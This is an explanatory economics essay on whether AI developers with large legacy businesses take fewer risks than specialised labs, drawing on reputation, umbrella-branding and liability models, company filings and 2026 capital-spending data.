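# Reputational exposure across product lines as a brake on AI risk-taking by integrated firms

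## What the claim is and which firms it concerns

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur's *'It's Super Important We Get This Right'*. This is the best-known form of a wider claim that AI developers that also own large older businesses will take fewer risks with AI, because a failure would reduce trust in everything else they offer, and therefore sales.

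The opposing view is that the large revenues from search advertising and office software let a company spend more on AI, release it sooner and survive an embarrassment that would ruin a smaller competitor. Knowing which view is closer to the truth would help predict how cautious AI companies will be when no law requires caution, and whether safety improves or worsens when a large company overtakes a start-up.

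An *integrated firm* is a company that develops frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and also owns large businesses that existed before frontier AI. A *specialised lab* is a company whose value comes almost entirely from AI models and products. An integrated firm's *legacy business* is what it sold before generative AI and still earns most of its profit from.

### External costs, reputation and shared names

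An external cost is a cost that someone's decision imposes on people who had no say in it and get nothing for it. The textbook case is a factory whose waste ruins the fishing downstream. The owner pays for coal and labour but not for the lost fish, so he produces more waste than he would if he also owned the fishery. He would *internalise* the cost if he bore it himself and so took it into account when deciding. This would happen if he bought the fishery, if the government taxed his waste, or if a court made him pay the fishermen.

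Dean thinks reputation can have the same effect without a tax or a court. In an invented example, a developer can earn $10 million more by releasing a chatbot now than by testing it for another six months. Early release carries a one-in-twenty chance of a failure that does $400 million of damage to people outside the company. The expected damage is $20 million, twice the gain, but the company doesn't have to pay for it, so it releases the chatbot now.

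Now let the failure drive customers away as well. A specialised lab loses $60 million of future AI sales, which is an expected loss of $3 million, and it still releases. An integrated firm loses the same $60 million plus another $240 million in search, email and office software. Its expected loss is $15 million, more than the $10 million gain, and it waits. (The $300 million it fears is not a measure of the $400 million of damage. It is only what customers would take away, and the two sums can lie far apart.)

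Customers' trust can be worth that much because buyers usually can't check a product before they pay for it. They pay more, or need less persuading, when they already trust the seller. If a good name brings in $5 million a year more than an unknown company would earn selling the same thing, and investors want a 10% return, the name is worth about $50 million. A scandal that halves the extra income destroys $25 million of that value, even if no court imposes a fine. Economists who study corporate misconduct call this the *reputational loss*, meaning the loss from worse terms with customers, suppliers, staff and investors, not counting fines and damages.

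Staff also belong on that list, and specialised labs can lose them too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in its listing documents that many employees had joined for its safety mission. It warned that morale could fall and people could leave if they came to feel that the company was not living up to that mission (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

Many integrated firms differ from other firms in having an *umbrella brand*, one name under which a firm sells several products, so that buyers judge each by the others. Google puts its name on a search engine, a maps service and phones. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 that its strong brands have helped it enter new product categories. A new product benefits from buyers' trust in the old ones, but if it fails, it may hurt sales of the old ones. Gizmodo's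 *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* described Google executives' worry in 2022 that a chatbot's mistakes would taint users' view of the company's more trusted products. A *spillover* is a change in demand for one product that follows from news about another. A firm's *reputational exposure* is the total it would lose across all its products if an AI failure made customers, partners or staff trust it less, which is $300 million in the example.

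Both of the largest integrated firms acknowledge such exposure. Alphabet warns investors that new products, including those that use AI, could "harm our brands and demand for our products and services". It adds that many of its advertisers and distributors can end their contracts at any time, so a loss of trust could quickly reduce its income. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 lists "brand, reputational, or competitive harm" among the possible results of its AI systems, and notes that many of its products depend on one another. These disclosures are fairly weak evidence about behaviour. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, and listing a risk doesn't mean that a company delayed a product because of it.

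### The developers in December 2026

The main American developers divide as follows. Their shares of revenue from outside AI are approximate, because no company reports that figure in its accounts.

| Developer | Class | Main older business | Revenue from outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Integrated firm | Advertising | More than 70% |
| Microsoft | Integrated firm | Office software, Windows, cloud computing | About 90% |
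| Meta | Integrated firm | Advertising on social networks | Nearly all |
| Amazon | Integrated firm | Retail, cloud computing | More than 80% |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Integrated firm since February 2026 | Satellite internet, rocket launches | At least 83% |
| Anthropic | Specialised lab | None | Practically none |
| OpenAI | Specialised lab | None | Practically none |

Alphabet's figure is the share of its 2025 revenue that came from online advertising. Its total revenue that year was $402.8 billion, according to the business site Verdict. The share from outside AI is higher, since Alphabet also sells phones, subscriptions and ordinary cloud computing.

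AI's share of Microsoft's revenue has to be estimated from two announcements. Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $331.8 billion for the year to June 2026, up 18%. A quarter earlier, the company had put its AI business at an annual run rate of $37 billion, which is what recent sales would total over a full year. That is about 11% of the company's revenue. The AI business had grown 123% in a year, though, and if both growth rates held, it would make up about a fifth of Microsoft's revenue a year later.

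Meta has earned about 98% of its revenue from advertising for years. Amazon's cloud division, through which it sells most of its AI, brought in less than a fifth of the company's revenue in 2025, and much of that came from ordinary computing and storage.

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue from Claude in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company has no advertising business to provide other income. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, though it announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Its income comes from ChatGPT and from selling access to its models, so it clearly belongs in the same class as Anthropic. The same division exists in China, where Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu own large older businesses,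 while Moonshot AI depends on its models for income.

The table is less clear-cut than it looks because firms are adding AI to their legacy businesses. Alphabet says it is building AI into products across the company, and Microsoft says much the same. If an AI feature inside a search engine gives dangerous advice, the harm to search is partly a direct product failure and only partly a spillover. Measuring spillovers requires separating the two, which gets harder each year.

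The other is that specialised labs are no longer small. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dean's contrast in 2022 rested partly on a start-up having little to lose, and that is plainly no longer true of Anthropic. The contrast that remains is that Anthropic could lose a great deal through an AI failure, perhaps nearly everything, but only in AI, whereas Alphabet could also lose sales of products that have little to do with chatbots.

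### Hybrids

SpaceX is the most unusual of the integrated firms. In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company merged with xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. According to the venture investor Tunguz's breakdown of SpaceX's listing documents, 61% of 2025 revenue came from the satellite internet service Starlink, 22% from launches and 17% from the AI segment. That segment includes X's advertising and subscriptions, so at least 83% of revenue came from outside AI. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) put the company's total 2025 revenue at $18.67 billion and its net loss at $4.9 billion.

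By definition SpaceX now has a legacy business to protect, but it may not have much reputational exposure. Starlink, Grok and X carry different names, and a household choosing satellite internet, or a government buying a launch, may not care what a chatbot wrote. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) recounted that xAI was already under growing regulatory scrutiny, after its chatbot had spread sexualised images, when it joined the richer company. So xAI's conduct up to that point can't count as the conduct of an integrated firm, and the merger seems at first sight to have rescued xAI more than restrained it.

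Share stakes blur the classes in a different way. After the November listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price, by Lichtenberg's count. Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models. Microsoft, which already had stakes in both leading labs, bought more Anthropic shares alongside the listing. In the quarter to June 2026 it booked gains of $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. It held about 27% of OpenAI when that company restructured in October 2025.

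Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic probably do little to make the lab share its investors' caution. Their shares have no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that class as mainly "strategic business partners", while control rests with the founders and with a trust that elects most of the board. Google would lose money if Claude failed badly, but Claude doesn't bear Google's name, and people who use Google's search engine would have little reason to leave. An integrated firm with this kind of stake can therefore profit from a lab's speed with less risk to its own brand.

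Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put pressure on Anthropic by threatening to stop reselling its models if they feared for their own reputations. Lichtenberg reported that about 44% of Anthropic's sales came through these companies' marketplaces between January and September 2026, up from 11% three years earlier.

### Where the two predictions part

People who expect restraint predict that an integrated firm will test for longer, release later and withdraw a faulty product faster than a specialised lab with equally good technology. They expect the difference to be greatest where the legacy business is large and shares a name with the AI. People who expect racing predict that the integrated firm will spend more and move at least as fast as the lab, especially when a rival's AI threatens the legacy business. A legacy business can give a firm reasons both to wait and to hurry. Alphabet, for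 example, lists damage to its brand among the risks in its annual report, but also warns there that people may change how they find information online and that new technologies "could reduce usage of our products and services".

The disagreement comes down to four points, and the invented example above has a number for each.

The claim depends on how much a failure would cost the firm. If a release has a one-in-twenty chance of failure and $10 million to gain, the integrated firm waits only if a failure would cost it more than $200 million. If real AI failures have cost such firms little, or only for a few weeks, a sensible manager will release the product and apologise if it fails.

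The expected loss also depends on whether losses spread across products. Of the $300 million, $240 million came from products other than the chatbot. If that part were half as large, the expected loss would drop to $9 million, which is enough to reverse the decision. Losses can also spread to other companies, which does nothing to encourage restraint. Microsoft warns that poor practices "by Microsoft or others" could make the public less willing to accept AI in general. To the extent that one company's failure hurts its competitors, it creates a further cost that the company itself does not bear.

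The views also differ over which harms count. Customers punish a firm for harms they notice and care about. *Third-party harm*, which falls on people who do no business with the firm that caused it, may not affect sales. In that case, the $400 million of damage stays external however many products the firm sells. Microsoft's report lists some ways harm to society could also hurt the company, including public controversy and action by regulators. These may work well for some harms and hardly at all for others. This is arguably the most important point for AI safety, since many of the worst outcomes would fall largely on third parties.

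The last factor is competition. Suppose that a rival releases its chatbot first and takes $8 million of business from the integrated firm during the six months of extra testing. That $8 million is the *cost of waiting*, the amount a firm loses by holding a product back while rivals release theirs. Immediate release is now worth $18 million against an expected loss of $15 million, so the firm releases immediately instead of waiting, even though its reputational exposure is unchanged.

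## The case that a large existing business restrains AI risk-taking

The idea that a legacy business can make a firm careful is older than frontier AI and grew out of work in economics on why sellers keep promises that no court will enforce. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gave an answer that much later work builds on. In their model, the law plays no role and managers care only about money. Customers can judge a product only after buying it, but they tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them from the next period on.

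The threat of losing customers is not enough on its own to make a firm keep its quality up. Competition pushes the price of a good product down to what it costs to make, and a firm that earns nothing above its costs loses nothing when its customers leave. It does better to sell one batch of poor goods at the full price and then close. Klein and Leffler concluded that a firm keeps its quality up only while it earns a continuing profit that cheating would end, and only if that future profit is worth more today than the one-off gain from cheating. An AI developer would cheat by releasing a model after less testing than its customers believe it did. It would gain the money saved on tests and the extra sales from an earlier release.

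Klein and Leffler apply this to firms with many products. If customers who receive one bad product buy less of everything the firm sells, then all its "nonsalvageable capital serves to assure the quality of each product it produces". Nonsalvageable capital is money the firm has spent and couldn't recover by selling its assets, such as what it spent building its name. Klein and Leffler also noticed that customers return more often to a firm with many products, so they can punish it sooner. A household might replace its phone every three years but use a search engine every day. If a Google phone disappointed it, it could switch to another search engine the same afternoon.

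The model assumes that a cheating firm cannot expand its output enormously at little cost, which may be less true of AI. If a firm can do so, the one-off gain from cheating exceeds any future profit, and the mechanism fails. At an interest rate of 5%, the limit is an increase of about 20 times what the firm would have sold honestly. Few manufacturers could expand that much, but the developer of a popular chatbot might, although each answer still uses some computing power.

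### How profit on one product secures another

Rasmusen's *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (2016) works out when a whole product line actually serves as security, which Klein and Leffler did not do. Its answer is narrower than theirs.

Some invented numbers make his argument easier to follow. Suppose an AI assistant costs a firm $12 a year per customer with proper testing and $10 without it. Customers pay at the end of each year, when they also find out which version they got. Nobody would knowingly pay even $10 for the untested version. The interest rate is 10%.

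At a price of $12.20, a careful firm earns 20 cents a year from each customer indefinitely, which is worth $2 today. A careless firm earns $2.20 once, at the end of the year, which is also worth $2 today. Below $12.20, cheating is more profitable, and customers who understand this will take a lower price as a sign of carelessness. Rasmusen calls this threshold the quality-guaranteeing price. In general it equals c + (1 + r)γc, where c is the cost of the careless version, γc is the extra cost of care and r is the interest rate.

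If customers value the tested assistant at only $12.10 and it costs $12 to provide, everyone would gain from its sale, but a firm with no other product can't sell it. At $12.10, honesty is worth $1 per customer and cheating is worth $1.91, so customers expect the firm to cheat and don't buy.

The incentive to cheat changes if the firm also has a monopoly in office programs. Suppose its office program has the same costs and number of customers as the assistant, but customers pay $20 because nobody else sells one. Honest production then earns $8 a year per customer, worth $80 today, while cheating would earn $10 once, worth $9.09. Cheating would therefore leave the firm about $71 per customer worse off.

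The firm now sells the assistant under the same name as its office program, and customers believe that a firm that neglects one product will neglect both from then on. Cheating on both products would be worth $11 in total, compared with $81 for staying honest on both. Customers can therefore trust this firm to test the assistant when it sells for $12.10, a price at which they would trust no other firm. The profit on the office program serves, in Rasmusen's word, as a "hostage" for the assistant. The firm keeps earning that profit by selling the office program at $20, but risks losing it if it neglects either product.

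If rivals also sell office programs, the firm has no surplus to put at risk, because competition lowers the price to $12.20, where honesty and cheating are worth the same. If it charges more to create a surplus, its customers go to a rival that sells only office programs. Rasmusen therefore finds that a shared name helps only a firm with a monopoly in at least one product. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviewed economic research on accidents and found a related pattern, in which reputation can make up for buyers' poor information about safety but does so less well as competition increases.

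Some legacy businesses meet the condition better than others. A US federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, so Google plausibly earns much more from search than it would need to stay honest there. Amazon's retail business has thin margins and many rivals, so the risk of losing it would restrain Amazon less than its size suggests.

Monopoly can also weaken the hostage, which Rasmusen's equations allow for. A monopolist's customers may stay after they have caught it cheating, because a poor product is better than none. Suppose they would still pay $17 for an office program that they know was made carelessly, at a cost of $10. The firm would then go on earning $7 a year from each of them after cheating. Cheating on the office program would be worth about $73, against $80 for honesty, and the surplus would shrink from $71 to about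 $7. That still covers the temptation to cheat on the assistant, which is 91 cents per customer, unless the assistant has more than eight times as many customers as the office program.

A legacy business restrains its owner most when it is very profitable and customers can easily leave it. Few businesses meet both conditions, which is probably the most serious problem within the theory. Someone who stops trusting Google because of its chatbot, but knows of no search engine as good, will keep using Google to search.

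### When customers notice only some failures

In Rasmusen's model customers always discover what they bought. Under that assumption, Cabral (2007), in *Optimal Brand Umbrella Size*, proved that adding another product of the same kind changes nothing. The firm has twice as much to lose and, since it can cheat on both products, twice as much to gain. (The office program helped only because it was so much more profitable than the assistant.)

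An AI product's quality isn't always clear from its behavior. A badly tested chatbot may behave well for months, and careful testing may not prevent a dangerous answer. Cabral goes on to a model in which a careless product sometimes works. Suppose it works half the time. If a firm sells two careless products under separate names, customers have a 0.5 chance of catching it on each. If both products carry one name, and customers abandon both when either fails, the firm escapes only if both work. The chance of that is 0.25, so the chance of being caught rises to 0.75.

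Klerman's *Reputational Economies of Scale* uses much the same idea to answer Rasmusen. If customers detect carelessness only some of the time, but more often in firms that sell more, a wide product range makes a firm more trustworthy even in a competitive market. In the assistant example, the quality-guaranteeing price falls from $12.40 to $12.27 when customers' chance of catching a careless firm each year rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A firm with several products could therefore undercut its smaller rivals and still be believable. This advantage disappears if customers respond to a bad product by avoiding only that product rather than everything the firm sells.

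The rise from 0.5 to 0.75 also supports the restraint view less than it seems to, because it assumes the firm is careless with every product. The more realistic worry is a firm that looks after its search engine but rushes its chatbot. The economists Cai and Obara argue that large firms are especially tempted to cheat in a few of their markets. Customers are no more likely to catch such a firm than to catch a specialised lab with an equally careless chatbot, though owning the search engine can make the penalty larger.

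High volume makes detection more likely. A fault that appears once in a million answers has about a 63% chance of showing up in the first million, and is almost certain to show up within ten million. A firm that puts one model into search, email and office software will reach those numbers quickly. But so will OpenAI with ChatGPT alone, so volume differs more between large and small developers than between integrated firms and labs.

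Hakenes and Peitz (2004), in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, come closest to modelling a small new product beside a large old one. In their model, a firm sells for two periods, and customers have some chance of detecting poor quality after the first. In an invented example, an AI product brings in $5 billion per period and costs an extra $3 billion to make properly. If it is sold alone, cutting corners puts only the next period's $5 billion at risk, so doing so is profitable unless the chance of detection is at least 60%. If it shares a name with a legacy product that brings in $100 billion per period, cutting corners puts $105 billion at risk, and a 3% chance of detection is enough to deter it. More generally, the model shows that a shared name does much to improve the small product's quality but little to improve that of the large one, which already had plenty to lose.

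Hakenes and Peitz even find cases in which a firm makes its small product well and sells it at a loss, purely to protect its name. A specialised lab would have no such reason to spend more on quality than the product could earn back. Their finding is perhaps the best theoretical support for the view that a large existing business restrains AI risk-taking.

If customers have less than about a 3% chance of noticing the fault, however, the firm in the example cuts corners despite the $105 billion. Hakenes and Peitz conclude that a shared name no longer deters corner-cutting when customers can easily judge one product and almost never judge the other. Some of the AI faults that most worry safety researchers may be this hard to notice, since a model could have one for years before anything triggered it.

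Customers may also react to a shared name by becoming more lenient. In Cabral's main illustration, a product made carefully works 90% of the time and one made carelessly works 60% of the time. If customers drop the brand after any failure, a firm that is careful with both products still loses the income from both in 19% of periods. If they drop it only when both products fail together, a careful firm loses that income in 1% of periods. The milder threat still keeps the firm careful if it puts enough weight on future profit, and the firm earns more because it is punished less often when it has been careful.

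However, a firm risks much less by neglecting a single product if customers are lenient. If a firm with these two products stops being careful with one of them, its chance of losing both incomes in a given period rises from 19% to 46% when customers punish any failure, but from 1% to 4% when they punish only a double failure. Customers might therefore be more forgiving of a chatbot's failures if the firm's search engine has worked well for twenty years. Cabral looked for the arrangement that suits the seller best and did not predict how customers behave, so only evidence on spillovers can show which reaction is more common.

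Cabral finds that firms that put moderate weight on the future do best to sell their products under separate names. A firm that did this with its AI would protect its legacy business from an AI failure but lose much of its reason to be careful.

### What each kind of firm stands to lose

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of developer could differ. An integrated firm and a specialised lab each have a new model ready. Releasing it now instead of testing it further would earn either of them an extra $1 billion. Early release has a 5% chance of ending in a serious failure, which would cost the developer $5 billion in AI sales. The integrated firm also owns a legacy business worth $1.5 trillion, and the failure would destroy 2% of that value, or $30 billion.

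A developer that cares only about money waits if

p × (D + sL) > G

where p is the chance of failure, D is the loss in AI sales, L is the value of the legacy business, s is the share of it that a failure would destroy, and G is the gain from early release. For the integrated firm the left side is 0.05 × $35 billion, or $1.75 billion, so it waits. The lab has no legacy business. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $5 billion, or $0.25 billion, so it releases.

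Suppose also that the failure would do $100 billion of harm to society. The integrated firm would then lose an amount equal to 35% of that harm, and the lab an amount equal to 5%. These losses don't compensate the victims, since the money goes to competitors or disappears from the share price, but they do affect each company's decision. The table adds two other ways of comparing the two.

| | Integrated firm | Specialised lab | Society |
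|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the model fails | $35 billion | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss at a 5% risk | $1.75 billion | $0.25 billion | $5 billion |
| Highest risk worth taking for $1 billion | 2.9% | 20% | 1% |
| Value of cutting the risk from 5% to 3% | $0.7 billion | $0.1 billion | $2 billion |

The last row matters because developers mostly decide how much to spend on tests, monitoring and security, and seldom face a choice between releasing and waiting. A programme that cut the risk from 5% to 3% and cost $500 million would pay for itself at the integrated firm. The lab would turn it down, even though its benefit to society would be four times its cost.

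The integrated firm would still take too much risk, accepting anything up to 2.9% when society would want it to stop at 1%. The case for restraint requires only that reputation closes more of this gap for an integrated firm than for a lab, not that it makes a firm as careful as it should be.

The result depends mostly on s, the share of the legacy business that a failure would destroy. In Klein and Leffler's model a cheating firm loses every customer, but a much smaller loss is enough here, because losing 2% of a $1,500 billion business costs as much as losing all of a $30 billion one. At 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion, which only equals the gain G, and below that the integrated firm would release, as the lab does. Even at 2%, it would release if the cost of waiting pushed G above $1.75 billion.

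The example also favours the restraint view by assuming the same AI loss for both developers. That assumption would suit a small lab, but a lab of Anthropic's size, worth about $1,500 billion, would need to lose only 2.3% of its value to match the integrated firm's $35 billion. If a serious failure would cost such a lab a tenth of its value, its expected loss would be $7.5 billion, and it would be more cautious than the integrated firm. The theory predicts that firms with the most to lose from an AI failure will be the most careful, whether or not they own a legacy business.

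### What a firm can pay in court

Courts can also make a developer pay for harm, and a legacy business gives victims something to collect. Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if it can't fully pay the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

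In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and ℓ is the harm an accident would do. A risk-neutral firm whose assets, y, are smaller than ℓ minimises x + p(x)y instead. It takes no care if y is small enough, and more care as y grows.

Suppose a court would order whichever developer caused the failure in the example to pay the full $100 billion, and the lab is worth $10 billion. The lab can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $0.5 billion and it still releases early. If the integrated firm can pay in full, its expected legal bill is $5 billion, and it would wait even if it expected to keep every customer.

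The advantage depends on the legal rule. These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so even a firm that couldn't pay in full may have reason to be careful. Shavell found the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence, though it remains for firms with very few assets.

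Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. A person with $30,000 who bought full cover for a $100,000 liability would spend 70% of the premium insuring money he would never have had to pay. Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance and making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. Parent liability matters for integrated firms because a firm that puts its AI work into a separate company may otherwise be able to keep its existing business's assets out of victims' reach.

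Small AI companies already seem to have this problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes it among companies that sell AI legal help, many of which are young and have limited funds. They probably don't internalise all the harm that bad advice could do to their users. They also often limit their liability by contract, but a rich company can do that just as easily.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether frontier developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Trout thought it very implausible that any of them would be unable to pay, but plausible that many start-ups would be. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, was a borderline case because it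 might have been able to raise the money from investors. By November 2026, $20 billion was little more than 1% of Anthropic's value, so the leading labs are now much closer to the integrated firms in their ability to pay a liability of that size.

Trout once treated the problem as the main flaw in developers' incentives but came to doubt that it matters as much as legal scholars had supposed. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Shavell's standard model counts only a company's current assets and ignores its expected profits, which Klein and Leffler thought kept firms honest. A lab with few assets and excellent prospects might therefore be more careful than the model predicts.

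A firm's wealth makes less difference for the worst disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that one estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. A firm with $400 billion could cover Katrina's damage three times over, but only 2.5% of the pandemic's cost. It would bear a larger share than a small lab could, but would still accept far more risk of such a disaster than society would want. Friedman proposes that the other frontier developers jointly cover whatever the responsible one can't pay, which would give integrated firms a financial reason to monitor the labs.

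In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate the victims. He proposes awarding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm actually done, after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Developers would pay for part of the larger risk while they still could. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that this wouldn't work for a disaster that came without such accidents first.

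Punitive damages, like ordinary ones, deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Weil's scheme would therefore probably restrain an integrated firm more than a poorly funded lab, unless the lab also had to carry insurance. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil lists compulsory insurance as part of his framework, with requirements that increase as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. Under such a rule, a lab without a legacy business would pay for some of its risk in advance through premiums.

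## The case that diversified revenue pays for faster racing

An integrated firm's wealth would let it compensate its victims, but it also pays for data centres, researchers and mistakes. People who expect such firms to race think these uses outweigh the fear of losing customers. Nobody seems to have set out this view as fully as Klein and Leffler or Rasmusen set out the theory behind restraint. The strongest version of the view has to draw on company accounts, two economic theories of shared names and a model of an AI race.

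Some executives have made parts of this case. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Both men were talking about money rather than safety, but no start-up could absorb a loss of that size.

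The argument is that a legacy business gives a firm money that outsiders can't withhold and makes the loss from any one failure small compared with the firm's other earnings. Customers may also overlook one careless product among many good ones, and the managers who want to release it may not be held responsible for the damage to the firm's other products.

### Who pays for the data centres

A start-up has to persuade investors before it can train a much larger model, but an integrated firm can use the profits from its older products if they are large enough. The usual test is whether the firm's capital spending, which goes to lasting things such as buildings and chips, is less than its operating cash flow, the cash its ordinary business brings in. If it is, the firm needs no outside money to build.

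| Company | Capital spending, 2025 | Share of operating cash flow, 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Latest share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $91 billion | 55% | $195–205 billion | 121% (July to September 2026) |
| Amazon | $128 billion | 92% | $220 billion | 125% (year to September 2026) |
| Meta | $72 billion | 62% | $135–145 billion | 106% (July to September 2026) |
| Microsoft | $65 billion (year to June) | 47% | $170 billion | At most 71% (July to September 2026) |

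The 2025 figures come from the companies' annual results. Microsoft's figure excludes leased equipment, but its 2026 plan includes it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' 2026 plans, which total $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

In 2025 all four could pay for their building out of their own income, though Amazon barely could. By autumn 2026 only Microsoft could. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over twelve months and a shortfall of $42.4 billion after capital spending. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes in a single quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The credit-rating company S&P expects six large builders of data centres, including these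 four, to spend more than they take in during both 2026 and 2027 (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*).

The simple claim that search or advertising profits free a firm from outside investors is out of date for three of the four firms. A weaker version holds up better. Steady income and high credit ratings let a company borrow cheaply, as 王 notes, so a legacy business now serves partly as security for loans.

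Outside investors in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can make expansion more expensive, but they can't easily stop it. They objected in October 2026, when Alphabet lost more than $500 billion of market value in a day after reporting that its capital spending had exceeded its operating cash flow and that its advertising revenue had fallen short of forecasts (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026). Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its own results. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, still told investors that the company could afford its AI programme and would spend significantly more in 2027 (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026). Meta is creating a class of non-voting shares, which will let it raise money while Zuckerberg keeps control (The Straits Times, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, 2026).

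They were also objecting to poor returns rather than to danger. An executive who wants to reassure them has a reason to release products sooner, since the chips in a data centre lose value whether or not anyone is using them. Heavy spending can therefore make waiting more expensive, wherever the money came from.

Companies differ in how much of their money comes from older products. Google Services, which includes search, YouTube and phones, brought in $96.3 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion of revenue between July and September, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud computing produced $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion of operating income on less than a quarter of its sales. Amazon's retail business contributes less than half of the profit, and its thin margins give the company little to protect.

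Capital spending also overstates what these firms spend on racing. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Much of the rest pays for computers that Amazon rents to customers, including OpenAI and Meta.

### Surviving expensive mistakes

Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, gives some idea of how large a loss a profitable company will tolerate. It lost about $88 billion between late 2020 and June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). It lost another $4.1 billion in the next three months, on revenue of $443 million, according to 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026). In those three months, Meta's social networks and messaging apps made an operating profit of $17.1 billion, even after a large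 legal charge. Reality Labs' total loss of about $92 billion is more than five times Anthropic's revenue from Claude in the first half of 2026.

After Reality Labs lost $6 billion in a single quarter, as reported in January 2026, Meta cut hundreds of jobs in the division and stopped developing its main virtual-reality app. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta is now moving some of the division's money to AI, though it still expects Reality Labs to lose about $15 billion in 2027. Zuckerberg's voting control may explain Meta's tolerance of these losses as well as its advertising income does, since a chief executive whom shareholders could dismiss might have stopped the spending much earlier.

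Reality Labs is also an imperfect guide to how Meta would treat an AI disaster, because Meta chose to spend the money and poor headset sales gave people no reason to leave Instagram. Meta's legal troubles are a closer comparison. In 2026 it agreed to pay US states about $18 billion over ten years to settle claims that its products had harmed teenagers, and took a $9.9 billion charge. On the day it reported that charge, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. Meta plans to appeal.

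Meta's shares rose by as much as 7% that evening, and the company raised the lower end of its spending plan by $5 billion. The settlement charge equaled about 26 days of its capital spending. Investors may have expected the settlement, and they were also reacting to strong sales, so the rise doesn't mean they thought the penalties were unimportant. But costs that would have bankrupted most start-ups didn't make Meta spend less on AI.

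A cushion affects decisions when managers particularly dislike losing a large share of what they have. To a manager who cares only about average profit, a $5 billion loss is equally bad at any company that can pay it. Suppose that releasing a model early earns $300 million for certain but carries a 5% chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $250 million, so the release is profitable on average. But a lab worth $10 billion would have a 5% chance of losing about half its value. If its managers dislike every halving of the company equally, which is a common way to model caution, they decline. Managers with the same attitude at a company worth $1.5 trillion accept, because the worst outcome would cost a third of 1% of its value.

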